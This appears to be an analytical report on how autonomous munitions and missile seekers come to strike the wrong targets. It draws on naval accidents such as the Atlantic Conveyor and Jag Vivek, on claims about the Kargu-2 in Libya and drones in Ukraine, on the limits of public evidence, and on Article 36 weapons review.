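*Known Unknowns*, the 2021 UNIDIR study, explains more broadly why results change in war. Holland Michel argues that an autonomous system needs data that are complete, relevant, accurate and aligned with the data its developers used. All four qualities are hard to achieve in war, because conditions are harsh, change quickly and include an enemy who wants the system to fail. According to Law in Action's *Smart Weapons Who Make Many Mistakes*, which cites him, even a speck of dust on a sensor might, in certain light, make software classify a civilian object as a military one.

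In UNIDIR's announcement of the study, Holland Michel called the failures of autonomous systems "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". The later experiments support "wide" and "inevitable" better than "unforeseeable". Engineers can now foresee that accuracy will fall on new ground or at a new angle, and they can measure roughly how much. A commander can use this knowledge to keep a munition out of places unlike those where it was tested. But engineers can't foresee which particular lorry the software will mistake for a launcher, so this precaution doesn't protect lorries inside the approved area.

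The numbers from these experiments do not transfer to a military seeker. Its developers may have secret images of the real targets from many more angles and places. The seeker may combine radar with infrared, and it captures many images of an object during its approach, while most of the experiments scored single images. These differences could make it more accurate. But the radar experiments used images already cropped around one vehicle, whereas a seeker has to find the vehicle first. Those experiments also had no enemy trying to deceive the software. Outsiders can't tell which of these differences matter more.

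The experiments show that a high score on held-out images is weak evidence, whoever reports it. Lohn (2020) had already argued in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* that testers should measure performance outside the training conditions and cannot assume good performance even inside them. A developer with a classified seeker can run the same checks in private by scoring it with the vehicle removed and with the background removed, and by testing it in a place that contributed no training images. Shaya's background checks required only two extra training runs for each setting.

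## Incidents in which missiles struck the wrong ship

Anti-ship missiles provide the longest record of accidents because they have searched for their own targets for decades. These accidents involve the launch crew, the flight and other traffic, which experiments on stored images leave out. Like the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, anti-ship missiles typically fly towards an estimated position, then search with a radar in the nose. For an older missile, the target profile may be little more than a ship-sized echo in the expected part of the sea.

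### Atlantic Conveyor, May 1982

On 25 May 1982, during the Falklands War, two Argentine aircraft fired two Exocet missiles at the British fleet. British warships launched chaff, clouds of thin metallised strips that return a radar echo. The usual account is that the chaff drew the Exocets away from the warships, and they flew through it and locked onto Atlantic Conveyor, a container ship carrying helicopters and stores. The strike killed twelve of her crew and destroyed ten helicopters.

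*Atlantic Conveyor*, an enthusiast's website, describes the fleet's plan for the carriers and Atlantic Conveyor to turn end-on to the missiles. This makes a ship's radar echo as small as possible, and the fleet hoped the Exocets would home in on the chaff instead. Atlantic Conveyor should have pointed her stern at the missiles but turned the wrong way. In the website's account, saving the carrier Hermes meant losing Atlantic Conveyor.

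The missiles probably worked as designed. They were searching a set zone for a carrier-sized radar echo, and a large container ship can return one. The ship they hit was probably also a lawful target because she carried military helicopters, so Argentina had little reason to regret the switch. But a neutral freighter of the same size in the same place would have returned a similar echo.

There was no limit on searching again after a false contact. A missile that ended its flight after passing through chaff would have hit nothing. No navy at war is likely to want that limit, because it would make chaff a complete defence. Without it, a missile decoyed away from one ship can go on to hit another.

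### Jag Vivek, December 1988

On 12 December 1988, an F/A-18 from the US carrier Constellation fired a Harpoon missile without a warhead at a hulk off Hawaii. The missile hit the Jag Vivek, an Indian merchant ship, and killed a crewman. *Navy missile accidentally hits Indian merchant ship, killing 1* (Deseret News, 1988) quotes the Navy's explanation that the missile passed close enough to the ship "for the missile's seeker to guide on it instead of the original target".

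The Navy had relied on keeping other ships away. The Los Angeles Times' *Missile Kills Merchant Ship's Crewman* reports that the Navy had closed several thousand square miles of ocean through a notice to mariners. The Navy said the Jag Vivek was in restricted waters and had caused the missile to be "diverted". The ship's captain disputed this, saying in the Los Angeles Times' *Freighter in Restricted Waters When Hit by Missile, Navy Says* (1988) that he was following a course the Navy had given him and had heard 40 minutes before the impact that he was out of the danger area.

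A freighter travelling at 15 knots covers ten nautical miles in 40 minutes. Both accounts could be true if the captain had left a danger area around the hulk but was still inside the larger closed range. In that case, the danger area was too small for the missile's search. If only the Navy's account was right, the closed range was large enough, but the freighter was still inside it and nobody noticed in time to stop the launch.

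Either way, the seeker worked as intended by locking onto a ship. The limit on where other ships could be failed, and nothing in the missile enforced it. Removing the warhead probably saved lives but could not make the impact harmless, because a 450 kg missile at 240 m/s carries about as much kinetic energy as a 40-tonne lorry at 90 km/h.

### The Taiwanese fishing boat, July 2016

On the morning of 1 July 2016, a petty officer on a Taiwanese corvette docked at Zuoying naval base was rehearsing for an exercise that would simulate a missile launch when he launched a real Hsiung Feng III, a supersonic anti-ship missile. It flew out into the Taiwan Strait and went through a fishing boat, the Hsiang Li Sheng, killing the captain and injuring the other three people on board. The warhead did not explode.

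Chen's *MND explains cause of missile incident* reports the defence ministry's findings. The ship carried four missiles, but only two had safety devices installed. The petty officer should have connected two "fire plugs", the connectors that carry launch orders to the missiles, but he connected four. His supervisor had misunderstood the orders for the drill and left him alone in the operations room, where the petty officer accidentally pressed the launch button.

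The Control Yuan, the branch of Taiwan's government that investigates officials, found older causes. According to its censure of the ministry, *糾正案文*, such ships had carried the missile for nearly six years without a drill doctrine or an operating manual. Crews sometimes left the connectors in the radar room, and the launch console was in combat mode during the rehearsal. According to the Control Yuan's *監察院公報【第 3073 期】*, a staff officer had struck the ship off the list of participants, but a clerical error kept it in the exercise.

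The ministry's findings, as Chen reports them, cover the launch but not why the missile hit that boat. Nobody had chosen the boat as a target, so the missile's seeker probably found it. Baird Maritime's *Rogue Taiwanese missile sparks speculation* describes the missile as able to home with its own radar and to carry a delayed-action warhead meant to explode deep inside a large ship. The missile may have passed through the small boat before the warhead could explode. It therefore seems to have worked as designed from the moment it received the launch order. A minimum target size might have spared the boat, but it might also have kept the navy from using the missile against small warships.

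Central News Agency (2016) puts the impact about two minutes after launch, which left very little time to correct the mistake. Baird Maritime gives the distance as about 40 km, while *Fisherman killed in missile mishap* (Pan, 2016) gives 40 nautical miles, or 74 km. Pan's figure fits the two-minute flight better, because a missile flying at about twice the speed of sound would cover 40 km in about one minute.

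A court later sentenced three navy men to between 14 months and two years in prison, the Taipei Times reports. The navy promised to redesign the missile system to prevent accidental launches. A redesign would protect against a careless crew better than another rule would.

### Konarak, May 2020

On 10 May 2020, during an exercise in the Gulf of Oman, a missile from the Iranian frigate Jamaran hit the Konarak, a support ship that had been putting out targets. The strike killed 19 sailors and wounded 15.

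The cause of the Konarak strike is uncertain. Overt Defense's *19 Killed in Iranian Naval Friendly Fire Incident* (2020) cites a state television account that the Konarak was too close to a target and the missile locked onto the ship instead. According to DefenseMirror's *Iranian Vessel Sinks During Anti Ship Missile Testing 19 Dead*, the frigate fired too early. Janes found that the navy's own statements gave no details, and that the claim that the Konarak had failed to reach a safe distance came from unofficial reports.

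These accounts could describe one sequence, in which the frigate fired before the Konarak was clear and the seeker then found the larger echo. Alternatively, the frigate's crew may have selected the Konarak's echo on their own radar by mistake, in which case the missile would have hit the target they chose. Outsiders cannot tell whether the seeker or the crew was at fault without launch data from the frigate.

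In most versions, a safe distance failed. For a missile that searches, this distance depends on how widely the seeker scans, which can be much further than the warhead's blast reaches. If the seeker switches on 10 km from the target and scans 20 degrees to each side, it covers a strip about 7.3 km wide at the target's distance. A ship beside the target would need about eight minutes at 15 knots to leave that strip, so launching even slightly early could be fatal.

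### Launch errors and seeker choices

| Ship | Did the crew mean to launch? | Did the seeker lock onto a ship nobody had chosen? | Limit that failed or was absent | Killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic Conveyor | Yes | Probably | No limit on searching again after chaff | 12 |
| Jag Vivek | Yes | Yes, according to the US Navy | Closed sea area was not empty, or danger area was too small | 1 |
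| Hsiang Li Sheng | No | Probably | Launch safeguards bypassed, and no target-size limit that excluded the boat | 1 |
| Konarak | Yes, but perhaps not yet | Unknown | Safe distance from the target | 19 |

Launch errors also happen with weapons that don't search a large area. In 1992, an American aircraft carrier accidentally launched two Sea Sparrow missiles during a NATO exercise and hit a Turkish ship about three miles away (Los Angeles Times, 1992). Interlocks and supervision can prevent such accidents, but they would not have helped the Jag Vivek, because the crew whose missile hit it had launched on purpose.

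A missile's ability to search makes a launch error worse. A missile that flies only to fixed coordinates over open water will probably hit nothing if a crew fires it by accident. If the missile can search, there may be no real target in its path, and in the search models the risk of attacking a false target is highest in that case.

### Why the record gives no failure rate

Researchers cannot calculate a failure rate because navies do not publish how many missiles they have launched. Four accidents would mean a rate of 1% if there had been 400 launches and 0.1% if there had been 4,000. Researchers would also need to know how many launches had another vessel within the seeker's reach, because a missile fired over empty sea cannot hit the wrong ship. Near misses are also missing from the record, since a freighter's crew may never know that a missile locked onto their ship, lost it and fell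 into the sea.

*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) gives figures for a case with better records. The Patriot, an American air-defence system, shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. These were 18% of its 11 engagements. Friendly aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, so the rate was one shoot-down per 20,500 sorties. Patriot crews may have had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, which would put the rate per observation below one in a million. All three rates are correct, so a navy could choose whichever best supported its case for or against a missile.

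Accidents in exercises are also easier to discover than those in war. The Jag Vivek was a foreign merchant ship whose captain could talk to reporters, and the US Navy had no enemy to blame. During the Iran-Iraq War, an Iraqi aircraft hit the salvage tug Salviva with an Exocet, killing a crewman. Iraq announced that it had hit a "large naval target", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Second Salvage Tug in Gulf Struck by Iraqi Missile; 1 Crewman Killed*. No public evidence shows whether the pilot aimed at the tug or the missile's seeker selected it.

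Official records may stay closed for decades. The National Archives lists a file of witness statements as closed (*Operation Corporate, Falkland Conflict*), though the submission to the inquiry into Atlantic Conveyor is open to readers at Kew, in London (*Operation Corporate, Falklands Conflict*). Press reports can also get simple facts wrong. The Los Angeles Times gave the Jag Vivek's length as 550 feet in one report and 250 feet in another, *The Nation* (1988).

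The incidents are therefore good evidence of how missiles come to hit the wrong ship, but are almost useless for estimating how often it happens. They show that a missile can hit the wrong ship without any fault in its hardware or software.

### Scharre's argument

Scharre argues that testing cannot remove every possible accident from a complex weapon. He relies on normal accident theory, which Charles Perrow set out in a book whose leading example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. There, moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two cooling pumps. The emergency cooling failed because someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown this. Each fault was easy to prevent, but nobody had foreseen the combination. Perrow expects such accidents in systems that are both complex and "tightly coupled", meaning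 that one failure leads to the next too quickly for people to intervene.

Testing reduces the number of software faults but does not remove them all. Scharre cites estimates that rigorous testing has in some cases reduced errors to between 0.1 and 0.5 per 1,000 lines of code. At that rate, the F-35 fighter, which he says has more than 20 million lines of code, would still have 2,000 to 10,000 errors. Some errors appear only in conditions that were never tested. Eight F-22 fighters lost all their onboard computer systems when they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific.

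His most important point for munitions is that a software flaw is present in every copy of a weapon, so all the copies can fail in the same way at the same time, which rarely happens with thousands of people. If a force launches 100 munitions, each with an independent 1% chance of attacking a false target, the chance of ten or more such attacks is less than one in ten million. If all 100 instead share a flaw that has a 1% chance of being triggered and then affects every one of them, there is a 1% chance of 100 such attacks. The average is one attack in both cases, so a commander who looks only at averages would not notice the difference.

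Scharre also considers how much damage a weapon can do before someone corrects it. A failing Harpy can hit at most one wrong radar, whereas a reusable drone could keep attacking until it ran out of missiles. This is an advantage of expendable munitions, but a smaller one when a force launches many at once and cannot call them back.

The four ship incidents support parts of this argument. The Taiwanese launch closely resembles the accidents Perrow describes, since it involved a misunderstood order, two extra plugs and an absent supervisor. The Atlantic Conveyor strike may be a small example of identical weapons repeating an error, because according to the website both Exocets hit the same unintended ship. However, none of the four incidents is known to have involved a hidden software fault.

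The claim that accidents are inevitable over a long enough time is also weaker than it sounds, because it is true of any weapon with a failure rate above zero, including a rifle. A commander needs to know how many accidents to expect in a campaign and how bad they could be. Scharre's case is stronger on severity than on frequency, because the shared flaw matters most for severity.

### The reply

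Weapons under human control have also hit the wrong targets. *Navy Error Alleged in Gulf Attack*, in the Los Angeles Times, cites witnesses and shipping officials who said an American frigate mistook an unarmed fishing skiff for an Iranian gunboat and fired on it, killing a crewman. In the first Patriot shoot-down, the software misidentified a British Tornado as an anti-radar missile, the electronic system for recognising friendly aircraft failed, and the operator approved the attack anyway. Army investigators blamed a culture of "trusting the system without question".

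Scharre accepts that people make mistakes but argues that a person who approves each attack can stop after the first one. The Patriot record only partly supports this. The Army put its batteries on standby after one shot down the Tornado. This may have prevented more losses, but nine days later another battery shot down an American F/A-18. The operator of that battery had brought the system to "ready" in response to a false missile track, apparently without realising that it was set to fire automatically. UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) also suggests that teaming people with machines would not be enough on its own to prevent unintended harm.

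A person is better able to prevent a mistaken strike when they can see the target and still steer the missile. Nobody had a camera view from the Harpoon that hit the Jag Vivek. An American crew did have one in an account Scharre quotes from the 1999 Kosovo campaign. They were guiding a missile towards a suspected radar when, 12 seconds before impact, the picture became clearer and showed what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered the missile into an empty field.

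CNA (2018), an American research organisation, recommends moving important decisions from the last few seconds to earlier stages of targeting, when people have more time. From 2009, the international force in Afghanistan planned more carefully for risks to civilians, for example by first establishing what civilian activity was normal in an area. CNA's analysis suggests that these measures reduced civilian casualties with no apparent harm to the missions. A similar survey could help a crew choose a search area for a munition, although it would go out of date faster at sea or on a busy road than in a village.

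Some military organisations have also run dangerous technology with very few accidents. After losing the submarine Thresher in 1963, the US Navy began SUBSAFE, a programme of strict checks on design, materials, construction and testing. The Navy had lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years. At that rate it would have lost about 13 more by 2003, but it lost only one, which did not have SUBSAFE certification. Better technology probably accounts for some of the improvement, but the drop is too large to dismiss.

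Scharre doubts that many armed forces could copy this for autonomous weapons, and points to the much worse record of Soviet and Russian submarines. *Machine Failing* (2024) argues that theories of normal accidents and of highly reliable organisations both take too narrow a view of software-intensive military systems, and looks for the causes of accidents in how armed forces buy systems and develop their software. The Taiwanese case fits this approach well, since the navy had fielded the missile without a manual years before the incident.

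Procedures can limit the damage from a flaw that all the munitions share, even when nobody knows what the flaw is. A commander with 100 munitions could launch four, find out what they hit, and only then launch the other 96. This gives up surprise and takes time, and it works only if another aircraft, a video link or people on the ground can show what the first four hit.

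## What can be observed of loitering munitions in war

Researchers who study loitering munitions in war also need to know what each one hit, but they have less access to evidence than the commander who launched it. Armed forces publish selected videos, manufacturers publish brochures, and investigators sometimes recover wreckage. Outsiders can often use these sources to identify the type of munition used in an attack, but they can rarely tell whether a person or the software chose the target.

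### The Bode and Watts study

Bode and Watts tried to establish from public sources how much control people have over these weapons. They chose the 24 munitions in their catalogue, from ten countries, to cover established producers (eight are Israeli and four American), newer producers such as Turkey and China, and munitions that had seen combat. They also included a few that never entered service, but left out armed groups and Iranian designs such as the Shahed-136. The sample is not random, so a share of the catalogue does not estimate the share of munitions in use.

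Bode and Watts relied first on material from manufacturers and defence ministries, because news reports can repeat mistakes or deliberate falsehoods. But manufacturers have their own reasons to mislead. Bode and Watts cite evidence given to a British parliamentary committee that companies play up autonomy in their marketing and play it down when the United Nations takes an interest. They also quote the political scientist Michael Horowitz, who says that the advertised autonomy often amounts to correcting the weapon's flight towards a target that an operator has identified.

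All 24 loitering munitions that Bode and Watts examined appear to navigate by themselves to some extent, and manufacturers or others describe at least eight as having software that recognises targets. Fourteen can carry a fragmentation warhead for use against people. Most reportedly let the operator both approve an attack and call it off. Bode and Watts nevertheless conclude that many have a "latent" ability to find and attack targets on their own, and that automation has already reduced the quality of human control over individual attacks.

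The brochures are reasonable evidence that recognition software has spread and the range of targets has widened. They are weaker evidence of how armies control the munitions in practice, because two armies can use the same munition under different rules of engagement. Bode and Watts acknowledge this gap and call for states to publish more about how operators train and how they control the weapons.

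Azerbaijan has used the Harop, an Israeli munition with both a radio seeker and a camera, so identifying a munition as a Harop does not establish whether an operator or the munition itself chose the target. In April 2016, an Armenian spokesman said that a Harop had hit a bus and killed seven military volunteers. A bus emits no radar signal, so an operator probably chose it through the camera. In the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, Azerbaijan reportedly flew old biplanes by remote control towards Armenian air defences so that Harops could home in on the radars that tracked them. In those attacks, the munition may have selected its target with the radio seeker. Analysts counted Armenian tanks, launchers and radars that loitering munitions had apparently destroyed, but did not specify which type of munition destroyed each one.

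The record from Syria has similar gaps. Russian state news agencies said in 2021 that the KUB-BLA, a small Russian munition, had struck militants in Idlib province, and one news report that Bode and Watts cite mentions civilian deaths. None of these reports shows how the munition's operators chose their targets.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known claim of an autonomous attack rests on a few lines in a 548-page report. In March 2020, forces of Libya's UN-backed government drove back troops loyal to General Khalifa Haftar near Tripoli. A year later, the UN Panel of Experts on Libya wrote that Haftar's retreating convoys had come under attack from uncrewed combat aircraft or "lethal autonomous weapons systems". It gave the Kargu-2 as an example of such a system and also mentioned other loitering munitions. ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reproduces the passage.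 The Kargu-2 is a 7 kg Turkish quadcopter that can fly for half an hour.

According to the panel, these weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator. It called this a true "fire, forget and find" capability. These statements describe how the munitions were programmed, but do not establish what any of them did in a particular attack. A munition that needs no link may search for any vehicle, or it may follow one that an operator marked earlier. The word "find" suggests a search, but Bode and Watts point out that the panel did not state whether any Kargu-2 was operating in its autonomous mode.

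The panel also wrote that the retreating forces suffered significant casualties while the two kinds of weapon continually harassed them. It did not attribute any particular death to Kargu-2. The Lieber Institute's legal analysis, *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), notes that the panel did not say for certain that such systems had killed anyone.

Some news coverage went further. Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya* reported that an autonomous drone "may have killed people for the first time" and that remnants found in Libya came from a Kargu-2. The remnants are evidence that the munition was there, but not of how it chose targets. The UN declined to comment, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. UNIDIR's *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons* was more cautious, adding "Or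 so it would seem" after its opening line about the arrival of autonomous warfare.

The manufacturer, STM, denied the claim, and its chief executive said in June 2021 that the Kargu-2 could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. Yet STM had earlier advertised both autonomous and manual modes, and a 2018 promotional video appears to show the drone identifying a parked pick-up truck before striking it. In later brochures, STM says the operator carries out the whole strike. Bode and Watts think the company probably changed how it described the drone, not the drone itself.

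That is plausible, since the new wording followed the publicity. But the old marketing does not prove that the Kargu-2 could search for targets either. The same video advertised an autonomous attack "through entry of the target coordinates", which means flying to a point that a person has chosen. The evidence shows that Kargu-2s were in Libya and that the panel believed they could attack without a link, but not who or what selected any of their targets.

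### Following a marked object or searching for a class

Part of the confusion over Libya comes from using "autonomous" for two abilities. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins et al., 2026) distinguishes "last mile targeting", which covers weapons that have limited autonomy or have lost their link, from systems that are autonomous throughout an attack. It argues that a criticism of one type does not always apply to another.

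When an operator marks an object and terminal guidance steers the munition onto it, the risk is mostly to similar objects nearby. In a class search, people choose only an area and a target profile, so false targets anywhere in the area are at risk, including ones no operator has seen.

The most credible reports from Ukraine describe terminal guidance. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyses combat experience for a Ukrainian drone regiment, told Business Insider that many Ukrainian drones have a "target lock". According to UNIAN, a Ukrainian news agency, the operator marks a target, and the camera and guidance software can keep following it if jamming cuts the video or command link. The Hornet, one such drone, communicates through a Starlink satellite terminal and can lose contact in a steep dive even without jamming. El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen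 solos hasta el objetivo* also describes the TFL-1, a module that gives several drone models the same ability.

Zhluktenko's description is believable because he has used such weapons and makes modest claims about them. He has a reason to present Ukrainian practice as responsible, but other reports agree with him. Janes had already reported that Ukraine was using drones that could attack pre-selected targets on their own. Valle (2026), in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, describes pilots who still fly by hand until neural networks take over for the last stretch. Russia's counterpart, the Tyuvik, homes in on targets that operators have chosen, according to its developers (Institute for the Study of War, *The battlefield AI revolution is not here yet*, 2025).

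Operation Spider's Web, Ukraine's attack on Russian airbases in June 2025, is harder to classify because people chose the bases and routes, but software may have chosen which aircraft to hit. Ukraine said the operation hit 41 aircraft. It also said that some drones lost their signal, continued along a planned route using AI, and armed their warheads automatically when they detected targets.

Zhluktenko says that every system now on the battlefield keeps a person largely in control. But an expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* says AI is selecting and recognising targets in practically every video that Ukrainian units publish of long-range strikes on Russian supply vehicles. Both could be right if operators choose a road or a convoy and the software then picks a lorry. The UNN article also describes automatic reacquisition, but most public accounts do not specify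 whether a drone that loses its target may search for it again, or how it tells that target from a similar one.

### Russian munitions that reportedly search

Reports that Russian munitions choose their own targets come mainly from Ukraine. In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence agency said that the V2U, a drone in use on the Sumy front, could search for and select targets using AI. Hubina's *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (2025) quotes the statement. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) describes the hardware, which includes a Jetson Orin computer module from the American company Nvidia. The agency also said that the drone could navigate by comparing its camera's view with stored images. Navigation alone would be a reason to install the module, so its presence doesn't prove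 that the drone selects targets. According to Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine*, the V2U's abilities depend on how well its developers have trained the software.

These articles all rely on the same agency, so they do not corroborate one another. OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025) adds that the drone has attacked groups of people, including at markets. That text is an AI-generated summary of a news article and gives no date or place for the attacks.

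Ukrainian officials also used stronger language when they described the MS001, a version of the Shahed that also has an Nvidia computer. In UNITED24 Media's *Russia deploys upgraded Shahed drones with Nvidia AI and Western tech*, the intelligence agency's experts refer to "potential AI capabilities". In Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field testing deadly next gen AI drone*, the Ukrainian general Vladyslav Klochkov calls it a "digital predator" that picks the most valuable target. The experts' wording fits the recovered parts better. To support the general's claim, investigators would need the software or a record of the drone's choices.

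In July 2026, the Ukrainian defence adviser Serhii Beskrestnov reported that a Molniya, a cheap Russian attack drone, had been found with a camera and a computer but no control antenna (*Digi24's O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei*). The drone follows preset waypoints and then searches for a target, according to Mediafax's *Dezvăluire. Rușii folosesc drone complet autonome, invizibile pentru detectoare și interferențele electromagnetice*. By October, he was saying that Ukrainian forces detected dozens of such drones a day around Zaporizhzhia (UA.News' *Russia is using drones capable of autonomously locating targets*).

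| Munition | Reported behaviour without a link | Who chooses the object | Who makes the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian drones with target lock | Follow a marked object | Operator | A Ukrainian military analyst |
| Tyuvik | Homes in on a chosen target | Operator | Its Russian developers |
| Drones in Operation Spider's Web | Follow a planned route and arm on detecting a target | Planners choose the base, software perhaps the aircraft | Ukraine |
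| V2U | Searches for and selects a target | Software | Ukrainian military intelligence |
| MS001 | Disputed | Unclear | Ukrainian military intelligence and a Ukrainian general |
| Molniya without an antenna | Follows waypoints, then searches | Software | A Ukrainian defence adviser |

None of these claims comes with a hit rate or an error rate. The figure of 41 aircraft does not show how many drones lost their link or what those drones hit, and a daily count of Molniyas does not show how many attacked a false target. Published videos don't provide these rates either. A unit that flies 200 missions and releases 20 clips of hits may have hit its target 20 times or 190 times.

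### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

In July 2026, a small Russian drone exploded at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two other civilians. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises a New York Times report that an experimental AI system guided the drone entirely by itself. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* gives a fuller account, in which investigators say that people sent the drone towards the general area of the petrol station. They say it then picked its own target, most likely the propane tanks, because its developers had trained it to recognise such objects.

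The evidence is much better than in the Libyan case. Investigators examined debris from this strike and others in the region, and found Nvidia computers but no communication antennas. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that the wreckage also contained unencrypted object-recognition software, so investigators could examine what the software searched for instead of guessing from the make of the computer.

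The words "most likely" mean that the investigators inferred the target from the software and the place of impact. The strike would count as a class search in any practical sense only if the software was choosing between several objects. The planners may have known about the tanks and sent the drone to find them, in which case they had in effect chosen the target themselves. The software's choice mattered much more if they sent the drone to search a wider area for any fuel tank. The mission settings could show which of these happened. Assuming the drone had no radio link, nobody could have called off the attack in either case when people came into view.

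Reports also differ on the hardware. Mediafax identified the computer in the Molniya recovered in July as a FlyCore board, whereas the August reports name Nvidia. Russia may be using more than one version, or someone may have misidentified a part.

### Why approval is hard to see

Video from a munition usually shows a target growing larger inside a box on the screen. The box can look the same whether an operator or the software drew it. The footage also comes disproportionately from munitions with a working link, since those without one cannot send any. A second drone may film the impact, but it does not record the first operator's screen.

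Wreckage has the opposite bias, because intact electronics often come from munitions that failed or that the enemy brought down. When photographs of unexploded KUB-BLAs circulated from Kyiv in March 2022, Bode and Watts could conclude only that the munitions had either malfunctioned or been disrupted by Ukrainian electronic warfare. We cannot estimate a failure rate from the photographs, because munitions that exploded left much less to photograph.

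Unless the antenna broke off in the crash, its absence from the wreckage is stronger evidence of autonomy than a powerful computer is, because it means that no person approved the attack during the final approach. A person may still have chosen the exact target before launch, since a drone can fly to stored coordinates or match a stored picture of one building without a link to an operator.

A flight log could settle much of this because it would record when the link was working, which commands arrived, which objects the software detected and which one the guidance was following. Suppose an operator marked a lorry, the link failed five seconds later, and the guidance was following a different vehicle at impact. The log would show that the munition had switched targets, which nobody could tell from a video of the explosion.

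Investigators would also need the mission file from the launch crew's computer, which contains the search area, the target profile and the recognition threshold. For a munition without a link, this file may be the only record that survives the explosion. A state with a duty to investigate a strike can use the file only if the crew kept it, and the other side's investigators will rarely see it.

A complete log shows that a person approved an attack, but not how carefully they considered it. An official at Elbit Systems, which makes the SkyStriker munition, described the operator's part in an attack as "really just dragging an icon on the screen". To judge how carefully an operator approved an attack, investigators would need the image the operator saw and a record of how much time they had to look at it. They would also need to interview the crew, who may have known things about the target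 that were not on the screen.

### Jamming and testing in combat

Armed forces also want munitions that work without a link for reasons other than jamming. The War Zone notes that an enemy can trace radio signals to find the operator. A munition without a link emits no such signals, and can hunt moving vehicles hundreds of miles beyond the reach of an ordinary controller. UNIAN adds that autonomy could let one person manage many drones, which matters to Ukraine because its army is smaller than Russia's.

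These arguments are strongest for terminal guidance. If jamming cuts the link to a drone without target lock, the drone may crash short of its target or hit something else. Software that keeps the drone on the marked vehicle may therefore protect bystanders as well as improve the hit rate, as long as it does not switch to another target. The arguments are weaker for class search, because when jamming prevents an operator from approving the target, the munition could still end its flight without attacking. Armed forces that reject this option accept more risk to civilians in return for more hits.

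Errors also carry military risks. One of UNN's experts warns that a drone sent 200 km by itself could make a mistake on the way and endanger friendly troops or civilians. He expects operators to remain necessary in the medium term, if only to guide the drone to the right area before it starts searching. Valle similarly suggests that full autonomy may be technically possible but is hardly desirable for the military.

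The pressure of war also encourages armies to field software before testing it thoroughly. Beskrestnov said in July 2026 that systems that select their own targets were in early combat testing in both Russia and Ukraine. He has also repeatedly claimed that Russia uses the V2U to train its neural network. If he is right, some flights that should have been tests before fielding are now attacks on real targets, in places where International Business Times and others report civilian deaths.

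Combat could in principle provide more evidence than peacetime trials. An army needs 299 flights without a failure to bound the failure rate below 1%, and at 30 flights a day it would fly that many in ten days. But it would have to find out what each munition hit and keep the software unchanged over those ten days. A munition without a link sends back no results. One with terminal guidance sends video only until the link drops, so the recording often ends just as the software takes over.

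## National legal review and approval before fielding

If an army discovers only in combat that its munition attacks the wrong objects, it is too late for the people already hit. Many states are legally required to examine a weapon before anyone uses it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, obliges each party to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon "in some or all circumstances".

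### What Article 36 requires

The duty covers weapons that a state is studying, developing, buying or adopting. A state that buys a munition abroad must still review it, because the buyer may have joined treaties the seller has not, or may plan to use the munition in different places. The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews new weapons under its own rules.

Reviewers first check whether a treaty that binds the state bans the weapon outright, as one bans blinding lasers. They then apply general rules. A weapon must not cause unnecessary suffering by its nature, and its users must be able to direct it at a specific military target and limit its effects. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions also prohibits weapons that would probably cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment. For a search munition with an ordinary explosive warhead,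 the only serious question is usually whether its users can direct it at a military target.

The International Committee of the Red Cross, in its 1987 commentary on the protocol, judges a weapon's legality by its normal use, as the state expects it at the time of the review. Any weapon can be misused, as when a soldier murders a civilian with a rifle, so if possible misuse were grounds for rejection, reviewers would have to reject every weapon.

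Whether a search munition passes legal review depends heavily on what counts as normal use. The same munition could pass a review for use in a desert but fail one for use around a motorway junction. Reviewers therefore need to know what terrain, traffic and enemy the armed forces expect. A manual that permits use only in deserts would not be enough to establish normal use if crews rehearse attacks on towns.

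### What changes when the munition selects the target

A legal review of a rifle can examine the weapon alone, because the soldier who fires it applies the law of targeting. That law requires the soldier to attack only military targets, take feasible precautions, and avoid causing civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. If a munition selects the target, the commander has to make these judgements before launch for everything in the search area, and the recognition software then separates targets from other objects. *The Utility of Weapons Reviews in Addressing Concerns Raised by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Copeland, Liivoja and Sanders, 2023) argues that reviewers should therefore examine the functions that affect compliance with targeting law as well as the weapon.

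*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that the duty to distinguish military from civilian targets restricts when and where armed forces may use autonomous weapons, but cannot justify a blanket ban on existing or near-future ones. If that is right, reviewers should usually approve a munition for use under stated conditions rather than approve or reject it outright. This fits the treaty's phrase "some or all circumstances".

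To set that envelope, they need false-acceptance rates for each kind of terrain and weather. They also need to know how the munition behaves when it loses its target, its link or satellite navigation. Some conditions will apply to the crew rather than the munition, such as a duty to survey the area shortly before launch.

The law sets no maximum error rate. Reviewers could compare the munition with the weapon that the force would otherwise use, but there is also little data on how often human crews make errors. Any ceiling, such as 5%, is therefore a policy choice, and the reviewers should record who made it.

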